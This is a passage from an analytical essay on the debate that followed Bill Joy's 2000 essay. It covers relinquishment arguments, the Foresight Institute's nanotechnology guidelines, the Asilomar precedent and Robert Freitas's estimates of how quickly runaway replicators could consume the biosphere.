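Joy also drew on the failure to control nuclear weapons. In a 1946 report, American advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan that grew out of the report, and the arms race began. Joy admitted that biotechnology and computing would be harder to control, because their civilian and military uses were harder to separate. In 1945 governments could separate the two fairly well in nuclear work, and they could detect tests and measure radioactivity. Inspectors of the newer technologies would have to look at companies' computer files as well as their buildings, so Joy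 expected fierce resistance over privacy and trade secrets. He hoped that new protections for intellectual property would make the inspections acceptable.

Finally, he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to expose colleagues who broke the rules, even if they suffered for it. Such whistleblowing partly answers Drexler's point that inspectors cannot see microscopic machines, because the people in the laboratory know what they are working on. It works best for large projects, which employ many potential whistleblowers, and does little about the lone extremist whom Joy also feared.

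### Merkle and Moravec on whether anyone could stop it

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford University, with Joy, Kurzweil and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle on the panel. According to an audience member's report in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), Merkle's message was roughly that responsible people had to get there first, or someone with a worse view of the world would. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and he avoided a clear answer. This left a gap in his case, because if the technology favours attackers, responsible people who get there first still can't protect anyone, except perhaps by threatening to retaliate.

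Merkle made the argument more precisely in an interview that June with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that relinquishment is useless unless it is "absolutely 100 percent effective". He argued that if 99.99% of people comply, the remaining 0.01%, who will be the least responsible, will develop the technology.

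This is true only if the remaining people can do the work. Suppose a technology would take 10,000 researchers ten years, or 100,000 researcher-years. If 99.99% of them stop, the one who remains would need 100,000 years. This example overstates Joy's case, because the rest of science would continue, and better computers, microscopes and chemistry would steadily reduce the work left to do. The people who ignored a ban might also include a wealthy state. Still, a ban that delays a danger by several decades is useful, and Merkle's all-or-nothing test doesn't count that benefit.

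The roboticist Hans Moravec used Joy's own premises to argue against relinquishment. According to a transcript of the symposium, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that the chance of stopping the technologies was "essentially zero" because they need no special materials and work on a small scale. He added that companies would keep improving them, because a firm with a slightly better process grows at its competitors' expense. He also expected the world to respond to an artificial disease with perhaps a thousand times as many people as had created it.

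Moravec's argument works if small groups can invent the dangerous technologies, but Joy had claimed only that small groups could use them to cause harm. Moravec expected that a new disease would most likely come from a well-funded military laboratory, which a treaty can at least try to control. His point about competition is stronger, since Joy agreed that commercial pressure was intense and offered little to reduce it beyond inspection and appeals to conscience.

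### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the technologies were feasible and often defended him on that point. But at Stanford he read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software. About half an hour later, according to the same audience member, he conceded that going ahead with everything would be naive.

Kurzweil (2000) set out his full reply that October in *Promise and Peril*, which distinguished several levels at which people could give up technology. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all of it. Broad relinquishment, which Kurzweil attributed to Joy, would give up a whole field such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil's own fine-grained version would rule out only particular designs.

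He thought broad relinquishment was impossible because nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards smaller components in almost every industry, not a single project that someone could cancel. A ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise. It would also mean telling people with cancer that researchers had cancelled the treatments that might save them.

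Kurzweil gave two examples of what he would forbid. He would ban any physical device able to copy itself in the natural environment, a rule from the Foresight Institute's guidelines, and any self-copying device that carries its own instructions. Merkle had designed an alternative, the "broadcast architecture", in which replicators must receive their instructions from a secure central server. If the server stops transmitting, they stop copying themselves. Kurzweil also wanted regulation, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

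Joy's essay did not call for a halt to all of nanotechnology, so the objections about cancer patients and the many small projects apply to a broader proposal than the one he published. Kurzweil partly recognised this when he wrote that any disagreement between the two men was about the "granularity" of relinquishment.

But their disagreement was also one of kind, because Kurzweil would give up certain devices and let people keep learning how to make them, while Joy thought the knowledge itself was the danger. A rule that replicators must get their instructions from a server protects against accidents by people who follow it. Someone who wants to cause harm, and has learned enough from the permitted research, can still build a replicator that carries its own instructions.

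Joy's approach has the opposite weakness. To stop people from learning how to build a dangerous replicator, a government might have to restrict much of ordinary chemistry and biology. A broader ban would sacrifice more medical benefits and give people more reason to cheat.

### The computer virus analogy

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up. Viruses copy themselves and had once seemed likely to destroy computer networks, but he estimated that antivirus software and the people who maintained it had kept the damage to much less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers. He expected critics to reply that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that this strengthened his case, because many people write viruses and the authorities respond fairly casually when the stakes are low. If self-copying devices could kill on a large scale, he thought,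 fewer people would release them and the authorities would respond much more forcefully.

The analogy shows that defenders can succeed without being perfect, but they succeed partly because they can recover from failures. A new virus infects some machines, engineers study it and write a fix, and the owners restore their files from backups. That works less well against a germ that kills its first million victims, and not at all against a replicator that destroys the biosphere.

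His comparison of damage with benefit has a related problem, because it averages over many small incidents, while Joy was worried about one very large one that would not show up in the average until it happened. Kurzweil's point about motives applies to some extent to vandals, but it doesn't apply to accidents and applies little to people like Kaczynski who want to kill.

### More on the cost in lives

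The philosopher Max More replied to Joy in May 2000 for the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted using technology to overcome human limits. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

He argued that it was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. Enforcing a ban by coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. If only some countries gave up the technologies, they would disarm themselves and leave the most powerful tools to hateful or authoritarian people. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster instead, and to build defences.

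Max More quoted Joy's phrase "we could agree, as a species" as though Joy's plan assumed such an agreement. Joy wrote only that if people could agree on what they wanted, they would better understand what to relinquish, and he added that without agreement there might well be an arms race. More also took him to want an end to genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology, robotics and all associated fields. More complained that Joy would stop the implants that restore hearing and sight, which Joy had not proposed.

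More's objection about partial compliance applies to what Joy wrote. It also applies to Kurzweil's narrower version, as More accepted. He thought careful developers should follow design rules but expected less careful ones to ignore them.

More's ethical argument was that people would die because of delay. Billions were living with illness and hunger that these technologies might relieve, and he also counted ageing, which he called the "serial extinction" of humanity. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which any sacrifice looks small beside an infinite loss. He thought Joy had biased the comparison by ignoring the harm relinquishment would do and how likely it was to fail.

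A simple inequality shows what they disagreed about. Let *p* be the chance of extinction if development continues and *q* the chance if responsible developers hold back. Let *L* be the loss from extinction and *C* the benefits given up by holding back. Holding back is worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*.

Joy thought *p* was high. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%, and Kurzweil's remark that humanity had a "better than even chance" of making it through. Max More thought partial relinquishment would make *q* larger than *p*. The left side would then be negative, and even a ban with no other drawbacks would be a mistake.

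If a ban did lower the risk, though, the lives lost to delay would not settle the argument in More's favour. With six billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average, even without counting future generations. That is slightly more than the number of people who died of all causes in 2000, so the reduction would outweigh a year's delay to technologies that could have prevented all of those deaths. Longer delays or smaller reductions could reverse the result. The lives lost to delay matter a great deal, but whether they are decisive depends on whether a ban makes people safer, which neither man could show.

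More also argued that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the best choice for someone who values the free search for knowledge and human progress. This argument would have persuaded few people who shared Joy's fears.

### Society as a brake

In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had written together about how people use information technology, argued that Joy's predictions focused too narrowly on technology and missed the society around it. They gave the example of R. M. Langer, a physicist who predicted in 1940 that families would run their homes and cars on uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Cost, politics, protest and unforeseen technical problems had all limited construction.

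They argued that technology and society shape each other, and cited genetically modified crops as a recent example. The industry had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years it faced new rules in Europe, protests in India and wary customers in many countries. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than $1 million from the licence and then faced hundreds of millions in costs to deal with contaminated crops.

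Brown and Duguid also argued that a replicator depends on its surroundings to copy itself, as an invasive seaweed does when it spreads across the Mediterranean because it has no predators there. They quoted Merkle's observation that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled environments. Early replicators would be fragile, so people could control them by controlling what they need. People had done this with germs for centuries, through sanitation, health codes and campaigns against spitting.

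The point about fragility is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory accident would produce grey goo. It is less reassuring about germs, which have already evolved to live in the wild, or about a device deliberately designed to survive there.

The social brakes they described had mostly worked on products that companies sold openly, after the public had seen them and had time to object. Joy told Walker that technology was changing about a thousand times faster than culture. The figure is rhetorical, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because a boycott can't stop a replicator that someone has already released.

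Brown and Duguid contrasted their social remedies with "the individual refusal of scientists", which they treated as Joy's main solution. But Joy had also called for international verification, and he told Walker that society would have to develop new mechanisms for making such decisions. Brown and Duguid wanted new institutions too, and compared the task with the reforms of the early twentieth century and the agencies that governments created for nuclear power. They differed from Joy mainly about how much time there was and the danger of overreacting. The economist Thomas Malthus's mistaken prediction that population would outrun food had helped to justify harsh laws against the poor. Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerated warnings about technology might likewise make civil liberties seem expendable.

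The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to relinquish. In a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still cannot agree on whether cars have been good for society. That makes it hard to see how they could judge a technology before it exists. This objection is a serious problem for a ban on a large field with mixed effects, but it matters less for a ban on engineered plagues, because nobody needs to weigh their benefits.

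### From relinquishment to steering

The essay attracted wide attention. In July, Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) reported that members of Congress and people close to President Clinton had joined the discussion. *The Times* of London wrote that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. But no government or major research funder adopted relinquishment. That spring, Clinton was asking Congress for more nanotechnology money, and one of the agencies that would spend it was the National Science Foundation, where Joy announced his personal refusal.

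Joy soon described his position more mildly. At the Pop!Tech conference later in 2000, he said that people had misread him as calling for a ban on some kinds of research and that he was only asking for common sense, according to the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research*. This was a fair answer to people who thought he wanted to end whole fields, but it is harder to reconcile with his essay, which proposed limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge and having inspectors enforce the limits.

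Joy later made more specific proposals. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT* describes an interview in which he said companies should have to insure themselves against catastrophes if their peers considered their research risky. He also wanted guilds of scientists with the authority to restrict access to dangerous ideas. Compulsory insurance makes companies pay for the risks they impose on others, and those with safer designs would pay less.

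Joy cited an objection to this in a footnote to his own essay. David Forrest had argued that no developer could ever pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so making developers liable for all the harm they cause would in theory stop them from starting. Mandatory insurance has the same problem. If the policy has to cover the worst case, no insurer can sell it and the requirement amounts to a ban. If the law caps the payout, the premium won't reflect the disaster that Joy cared about most. The proposal is more useful for large accidents that an insurer could survive.

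In a later talk at the TED conference, Joy still denied that more technology could solve the problem, but he now recommended better policy and using markets. Peterson quotes him in *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* as saying, "We can't pick the future, but we can steer the future." This was close to guided development, although the guilds show that he had not given up on keeping some knowledge out of circulation.

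### The essay after a quarter of a century

Joy's forecasts have had mixed success. Nobody built an assembler within the 20 years he forecast, and molecular electronics did not replace silicon chips. His guess that intelligent machines might be possible by 2030 looks much more plausible. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might be only a year or two away.

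On AI, Joy did better than several of his critics. Dertouzos argued that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts collectively gave a zero, on a scale of zero to five, to the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings. AI models now hold fluent conversations and do much of the work of skilled programmers. That progress removes one of the main reasons Joy's critics gave for not worrying, though it doesn't show that he was right about extinction.

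James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours faster economic growth, argued in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* (about 2024) that Joy's essay was not prescient. In his view, Joy's nanomachines were still a science fiction cliché, gene editing seemed more promising than frightening, and AI had only recently become powerful enough to justify a serious debate. He suggested that the essay may nevertheless have done harm, because fear of the dangers Joy described was a possible reason the American nanotechnology programme never pursued molecular manufacturing.

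Pethokoukis is right about assemblers. But the medical promise of gene editing does not contradict Joy, who expected great benefits from it and feared what a few people would do with the same knowledge. He also offers no evidence that the programme's officials avoided molecular manufacturing because they thought it was dangerous. They could have ignored it because they thought it was impossible.

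Amodei takes Joy's fear of misuse seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) titled his section on the destructive misuse of AI "A surprising and terrible empowerment", a phrase from Joy's sentence about extreme individuals, as the blog summary *Dario Amodei's 《The Adolescence of Technology》* also notes. But Amodei does not propose relinquishment, and his essay does not support the ban on superintelligence that some others now call for. He wants companies to take voluntary precautions and governments to intervene as "surgically" as possible, with simple rules that do little collateral damage. This is much closer to Kurzweil's position than to Joy's, as one might expect from someone whose company develops the technology.

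Amodei thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, but he would wait for better evidence of an imminent and concrete danger, partly because rules made too early can backfire and lose public support. Joy argued in 2000 that waiting was a mistake, because the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication might come without warning, and people who did the right thing only as a last resort might lose the chance to do it.

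## The Foresight Guidelines for a technology not yet built

From 19 to 21 February 1999, fourteen months before Joy's essay appeared, a small group met in Monterey, California, to write safety rules for molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation in Palo Alto, held the workshop. Drexler and Merkle took part, as did Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the research foundation and became the main author of the rules' later versions, and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee.

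Reynolds (2001), in *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology*, recalled his surprise that participants from very different backgrounds agreed on several points. They thought nobody could stop the technology and that trying would only push the research into rogue nations. They believed sensible regulation and openness could still control the risks. But they thought it was too early for legislation, because so little was known that a comprehensive legal code would probably be disastrous.

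The group was still debating whether its draft was ready to publish when Joy's essay made the subject famous. The group invited Joy to a discussion in May 2000, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The first public version of the guidelines came out on 14 June, according to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

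### One device under the rules

The central rule in the Foresight Institute's June 2000 guidelines is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Most of the other technical rules are ways to ensure this.

Suppose a company wants to make diamond fibre. Its engineers design a machine the size of a bacterium that floats in a tank, feeds on sugar and carries complete instructions for building itself. They put one in the tank and let it copy itself until there are billions. Then all the machines switch to making fibre.

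This design breaks the central rule, because sugar is common in nature and a machine that escaped down a drain could keep copying itself. The drafters' remedy was an artificial fuel or the kind of "vitamin" that Drexler had proposed in 1986. The engineers could redesign one bearing so that it needs a synthetic compound, which they add to the tank. An escaped machine might take some of the compound with it, but if it has enough for ten copies, it and its descendants can build only ten more machines in total.

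The company could also use Merkle's broadcast architecture, transmitting instructions to the machines instead of storing them inside. This safeguard and the vitamin fail in different circumstances. If the tank bursts, the vitamin spills out with the machines, but the signal may not reach them outside.

If the company insists on storing the instructions in the machine, it has to worry about evolution. Growing from one machine to the 69 billion in Drexler's bottle takes about 69 billion copies. If one copy in a million goes wrong, nearly 69,000 machines will have altered instructions. Most will probably work badly or not at all, but one might be able to build its bearing from a natural substance, and its descendants would no longer need the vitamin.

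The guidelines therefore called for any instructions stored on board to be encrypted so that a copying error would turn them into nonsense. A machine with damaged instructions could then build nothing, so there would be no working variants for natural selection to favour. Engineers would have to choose the cipher carefully, because with some common ones a single wrong bit in the stored text produces only a single wrong bit in the decoded text. Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found encryption the most interesting idea in the guidelines and wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar against viruses.

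Other rules deal with theft and tracing. The machines would stop working on a set date and would keep audit trails so that investigators could find out where a batch came from. Control signals would run through the whole device so that a thief could not remove the arm and use it separately.

Under the guidelines, the company could sell its fibre to almost anyone but could share the ability to make it only with responsible developers who had agreed to the same rules. Developers who refused would, if possible, lose access to patents, technology and markets. That penalty would work only while those who followed the rules had something the others needed, so a rival who was already ahead could ignore it.

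With all these changes, the machine would be much less likely to cause an accident. An expert who wanted to cause harm could still build a version without them.

### From safe replicators to none

In 2004 Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines as scorecards. By then Phoenix and Drexler had argued that factories did not need replicators. In the new version, Jacobstein asked developers to use none in their manufacturing systems. The fibre company would have had to start again with fixed machinery or get approval for an exception.

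Companies were to give themselves between 0 and 5 points on each of eight statements. Every statement counted equally, so a company could score zero for using replicators and zero for making them able to live in the wild, and still get 30 points out of 40 if it did everything else perfectly. The Foresight Institute anticipated this kind of objection and said that precise scoring was unnecessary at that stage, since it mainly wanted developers to start assessing themselves.

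Jacobstein used comments from Joy, Kurzweil, Gubrud and others for the next version, draft version 6, which followed in April 2006. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) separated nanomaterials from molecular manufacturing and concentrated its warnings on "autonomous" replicators, which carry both the machinery and the instructions to copy themselves. Jacobstein thought responsible organisations could safely use other replicators, for instance to monitor the environment, if the designs had several independent safeguards.

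He also accepted that a determined group of terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, build an autonomous replicator, and that professional rules would not stop them. He wanted monitoring and an artificial "immune system" to address that threat. The drafters never endorsed a treaty, and they repeated Merkle's warning about bans that are only 99.99% effective.

### The precedent of recombinant DNA

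The drafters hoped that developers would restrain themselves before governments imposed badly informed controls. Their model was recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms.

Reynolds (2003) recounts the history in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg was planning work with a tumour virus and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some scientists feared that the work might create an infectious form of cancer, and Berg agreed to wait. In 1974 he and other leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Scientists generally did so until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar, a conference centre near Monterey, to agree on how to resume.

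The scientists matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Physical containment meant specially equipped laboratories and trained staff. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could survive only in a laboratory, which is the same idea as the vitamin. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scientists' work into rules for the research it paid for. The NIH relaxed these rules as experience accumulated. Many private companies followed them voluntarily, and some licence agreements required compliance.

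Lewis (2009), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, found no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar, and concluded that the scientists who had seen little risk were right. If the experiments were never very dangerous, their safety record can't show that the precautions would have contained a real threat. Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can agree to a temporary halt, keep to it, and then replace it with rules that they loosen as they learn more.

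### Why the precedent fits badly

Lewis mainly objected that Asilomar governed a technology that people already had. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported impressive results from the new methods, though no practical applications yet, in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The organisers knew which experiments worried them and which laboratories could do them. Researchers who agreed to the rules could go back to work, and the NIH could refuse to fund those who didn't.

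The Foresight Institute had none of these advantages. There were no replicator experiments to postpone, so nobody was waiting for permission to continue. No funding agency had a programme it could attach the rules to. Lewis wrote in 2009 that none of the basic work needed over the following decade depended on guidance about escaping replicators. He thought nanomaterials, which companies were already selling, were the closer parallel.

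Lewis also argued that Asilomar succeeded because the participants kept to one question that science could answer, how to contain the organisms. They left out biological weapons, patents, gene therapy and genetically modified food, several of which caused bitter disputes later. He thought they were right, because a wider meeting might never have settled the safety question. But this meant Asilomar offered no guidance on how to settle such disputes in advance.

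The Foresight drafters took a somewhat broader view and also discussed weapons, poverty and the environment, but their detailed rules were mostly about replicators. Lewis considered accidental grey goo a "red herring" that distracted from harder problems, such as weapons, government surveillance and what people would live on if machines did their jobs. This is a fair criticism of the document's balance, since the June 2000 version offered little on weapons beyond a call for somebody to develop "effective means" of restricting misuse.

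Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and satellite radio entrepreneur, made a related complaint. Rothblatt (2006), in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, noted that the drafters thought self-replication unnecessary and unlikely, yet devoted nearly half of the guidelines to it. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because an unlikely accident may deserve careful rules if the damage would be enormous. Two other criticisms are harder to answer. The drafters wanted rules that were both very specific and minimal, although rules usually get longer as they get more specific. They also didn't tell developers what to do with their scores.

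Rothblatt wanted to allow replicators that work in the open, because they might help after a disaster. A treaty would give the exclusive right to produce replicators to one international organisation, IntelRep, modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran communications satellites. Every member country would own a share and could buy more. It would also have to let inspectors monitor its companies and prosecute anyone who broke the monopoly. IntelRep would fund itself by selling what its replicators made, and its laboratories on different continents would compete with one another.

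This plan would give poor countries a stake in the technology, which voluntary guidelines could not. It would also need the kind of inspection that Drexler had thought nearly impossible. Rothblatt thought a profitable organisation would have more reason to take risks than an ordinary government agency, and counted this as an advantage. For replicators that could live in the wild, it seems more like a reason to worry. Kurzweil supported the proposal because he thought a defence against hostile replicators would eventually have to copy itself too. If he was right, the central rule of the guidelines would prevent responsible developers from building that defence.

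### Reynolds's defence of soft law

Reynolds wrote the fullest defence of the guidelines in his 2003 *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* article. He compared a ban, a military monopoly and modest regulation of open civilian research.

He made much the same case against a ban as Drexler and Merkle, but added some practical detail. The research relied mainly on computers and scanning probe microscopes, which were inexpensive and which laboratories often built themselves, so inspectors would have nothing unusual to look for. A ban limited to assemblers would leave nearly all the preparatory research legal, while a wider one would also cover much of chip manufacturing and biotechnology. Researchers would need official approval for anything close to what was banned, which would slow honest work without stopping people who hid theirs.

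Reynolds used a case from 1953 to illustrate the trouble with military secrecy. A prominent scientist from the wartime atomic bomb project, who had since left government work, told the Atomic Energy Commission that he had done some weapons calculations in his own laboratory and asked for a secure safe to keep them in. He had no security clearance, so it was illegal for him to have made the calculations or to look at them. Reynolds expected similar rules to cause even more trouble in nanotechnology, where more people had the relevant knowledge.

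Reynolds preferred soft law, the professional norms and expectations that people follow without a legal penalty. Colleagues can notice misconduct that an official would miss. They may follow norms where the law can't reach them, and they pass those norms on to the people they work with. Strict law can also defeat its own purpose. He cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that American rules on toxic substances in the workplace were so demanding that the regulator had controlled only ten of many.

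Reynolds also hoped that the guidelines would protect the field from panicky legislation. In 1995 *Time* magazine ran a sensational cover story about internet pornography, drawing on a study that was later discredited. The story is generally thought to have led to the Communications Decency Act. If members of Congress took a sudden interest in nanotechnology, they would at least have the guidelines as a considered text to start from.

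These are good arguments for professional norms, although Reynolds had helped to write the ones he was defending. Such norms also need a profession to uphold them, and molecular manufacturing barely had one. Reynolds admitted that soft law was not enough on its own and that deliberate abuse was a more serious problem than accidents. He thought that even in biotechnology the system would need reviewing, now that ordinary laboratories could synthesise viruses with equipment anyone could buy.

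Reynolds's strongest argument against a ban also counts against the guidelines. Like Merkle, he thought that even a nearly perfect ban would fail because rogue states would carry on, but those states would ignore voluntary guidelines as well. Reynolds could answer that the guidelines, unlike a ban, leave responsible countries free to develop countermeasures. In that case, protection against deliberate attack depends on whether the countermeasures work, and the guidelines only reduce accidents in the meantime.

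### Who adopted them

The drafters wanted organisations that paid for molecular manufacturing research to endorse and adopt the guidelines. Zyvex, a Texas nanotechnology company, became the first corporate supporter in June 2000. Its chief executive, James Von Ehr, said that funding agencies, including military ones, should require researchers to pledge to follow the guidelines. But Zyvex's support was hardly independent, because Freitas and Merkle both worked there and had helped prepare the text.

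The guidelines came closest to official use in 2003, when they influenced the wording of an amendment to a nanotechnology bill in the US House of Representatives, according to Freitas and Merkle. The House version would have required a review of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, kept a version of this requirement, ordering one study of the need for standards, guidelines or strategies for responsible development, including for self-replicating machines, and another of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible.

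Studying whether rules were needed was still far from adopting any, and Foresight kept trying to get its guidelines adopted. One of its researchers, David Forrest, cited them at a Senate meeting on nanotechnology regulation in April 2006. He also joined the committee writing international standards for the field. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* reports that the committee had worked for three years without ratifying a definition of "nanotechnology".

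Jacobstein's history of the guidelines lists many reviewers, conferences and hearings, but no laboratory, funder or government that had adopted them. Some may have adopted them without publicity. Jacobstein conceded that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult", though he believed the guidelines had achieved their other aim of starting a discussion.

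Even wide adoption would have revealed little about whether the rules worked. Zyvex gave up nothing by promising not to release replicators, because it had none, whereas AI companies make voluntary commitments about systems they already sell. Nobody can know whether nanotechnology developers would have kept their promises with a competitor close behind, whether the vitamin and encryption safeguards would have worked, or who would have decided which developers were "responsible". The absence of accidents is not evidence that the rules worked either, since there were no machines to cause them.

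The guidelines did test whether organisations would make a promise that required almost nothing of them, and few are known to have made it. This is weak evidence that self-regulation fails, because a funder that thought assemblers impossible had no reason to ask for a pledge about them, and one that thought them possible may not have wanted to draw attention to the risk that its research could lead to replicators.

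## Building defences before the danger

The Foresight Guidelines might have prevented accidents among careful developers, but they offered no protection against anyone who ignored them. Such protection would require defences, and Drexler had admitted in 1986 that he could not yet describe a working one. In the spring of 2000, Freitas tried to work out how much time people would have to notice and stop runaway replicators.

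### How fast an outbreak could grow

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas started from the fastest outbreak he thought plausible. He estimated that a replicator able to live on any kind of organic matter would need at least 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds, a tenth of the time Drexler had assumed. All living things together weigh about five trillion tonnes, and about 23% of that is carbon, the main ingredient of the diamond-like machines he had in mind. If nothing slowed the copying, a single replicator and its copies could turn all that carbon into more machines in about two hours.

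Free-floating replicators travel at about the speed of the wind, so an outbreak from one laboratory would need about a month to reach the whole world. An attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing replicators at a million evenly spaced sites at once. The designs of the time also contained a lot of sulphur, which is scarce in living things. Gathering enough might make copying up to 41 times slower, though a different design might need less.

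Waste heat is harder to avoid. Machines that take molecules apart and rebuild them give off heat, and enough of them would warm the planet. A fast outbreak would be easy to detect from its heat, and a very fast one would boil or burn the organic matter it fed on. A slow outbreak would stay cooler but give people more time to find it.

### Where the 20 months come from

Freitas considered the last doubling, when replicators that have already consumed half the biosphere consume the other half. He asked how long this would have to take to keep the planet from warming by more than about 4 °C, which he thought was close to the smallest change that climate scientists would detect immediately. The calculation has three steps:

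1. Building a kilogram of product wastes about 100 megajoules. For 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of biomass, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules.
2. A warmer surface radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. In Freitas's simplified model, which leaves out the greenhouse effect, the Earth sheds all the heat it gets from the Sun at 8 °C. At 12 °C it can shed about 10¹⁶ watts more.
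3. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounded to 20.

Other temperatures and more efficient machines give very different answers.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | At 10 MJ per kg | At 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 11 days | under 3 hours |
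| 100 °C | about 2 weeks | 1 to 2 days | about 20 minutes |

The result depends most on the 100-megajoule figure, which Drexler gave for machinery that was not designed to save energy. He thought a nearly reversible process might waste as little as 0.1 megajoules. Freitas replied that no known design came close to this, and that plants, after a very long evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. He also expected a machine that could digest everything from wood to insects to be especially wasteful.

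Freitas used a high estimate of how much material the replicators would have to process. Drexler's figure is for a kilogram of finished product, but Freitas applied it to all the biomass, even though he expected the finished replicators to weigh only 23% as much. If only the finished machines count, the whole outbreak would waste about 1.2 × 10²³ joules, which the Earth could shed in about four and a half months at the same temperature. This lower total also fits better with his estimate that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, since replicators that live on biomass cannot waste five times the energy it contains, as the higher total implies.

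His temperature limit errs in the other direction. People would probably notice a sudden warming of 1 °C, and an outbreak that stayed below that would take about four times as long. Very slow outbreaks would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimated would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year.

With these corrections, an outbreak that stays cool would still give months or years of warning, provided the machines waste about as much energy as Drexler expected. But someone who wants to destroy the biosphere has no reason to limit the heat, because a temperature of 100 °C would kill everything living even if the replicators failed to finish copying themselves.

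### What the defenders would need

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every kind of outbreak he examined in time for an effective defence. But he assumed the defenders would have molecular nanotechnology as sophisticated as the attacker's.

In his "grey dust" scenario, the warning is much shorter than 20 months. These replicators would float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight, so the calculation about burning biomass does not apply. If a single machine started the outbreak and its descendants spread without delay, the dust would reach 1% of full opacity in 1.85 days, enough for existing instruments to detect the dimming. It would reach full opacity about three and a half hours later. Growth would then slow because the machines would shade one another, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

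Freitas planned to use those days to sweep the atmosphere with extremely fine nets, carried by robots that could not copy themselves. One sweep would take about 24 hours and require 88 kilograms of robots at each of a million sites, or roughly one site per town. Somebody would have to build and distribute those 88,000 tonnes of robots before anyone knew they were needed. Sensitive dust monitors might give a much earlier warning, but they too would have to be installed beforehand.

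An attacker might let replicators multiply quietly and switch them to destruction once there were enough. Freitas thought defenders had several advantages during the quiet phase. They could stockpile machines in advance and use them only for fighting, while the replicators had to copy themselves and hide at the same time. It also takes less effort to wreck a complicated machine than to build one. Once the destruction began, all of the defenders' advantages except the stockpile would shrink or disappear.

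He therefore wanted to catch the replicators while they were still multiplying. He calculated that defenders would need 10²¹ microscopic monitors, using about 10 gigawatts of power, to check every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Another 100 billion monitors inside each person could check every cell in the body once a day. This would be an active shield, and nobody knew how to build any part of it. Drexler worried about the period after the first replicators but before the first defences, when a satellite could detect the replicators but nobody would have any defences to send against them.

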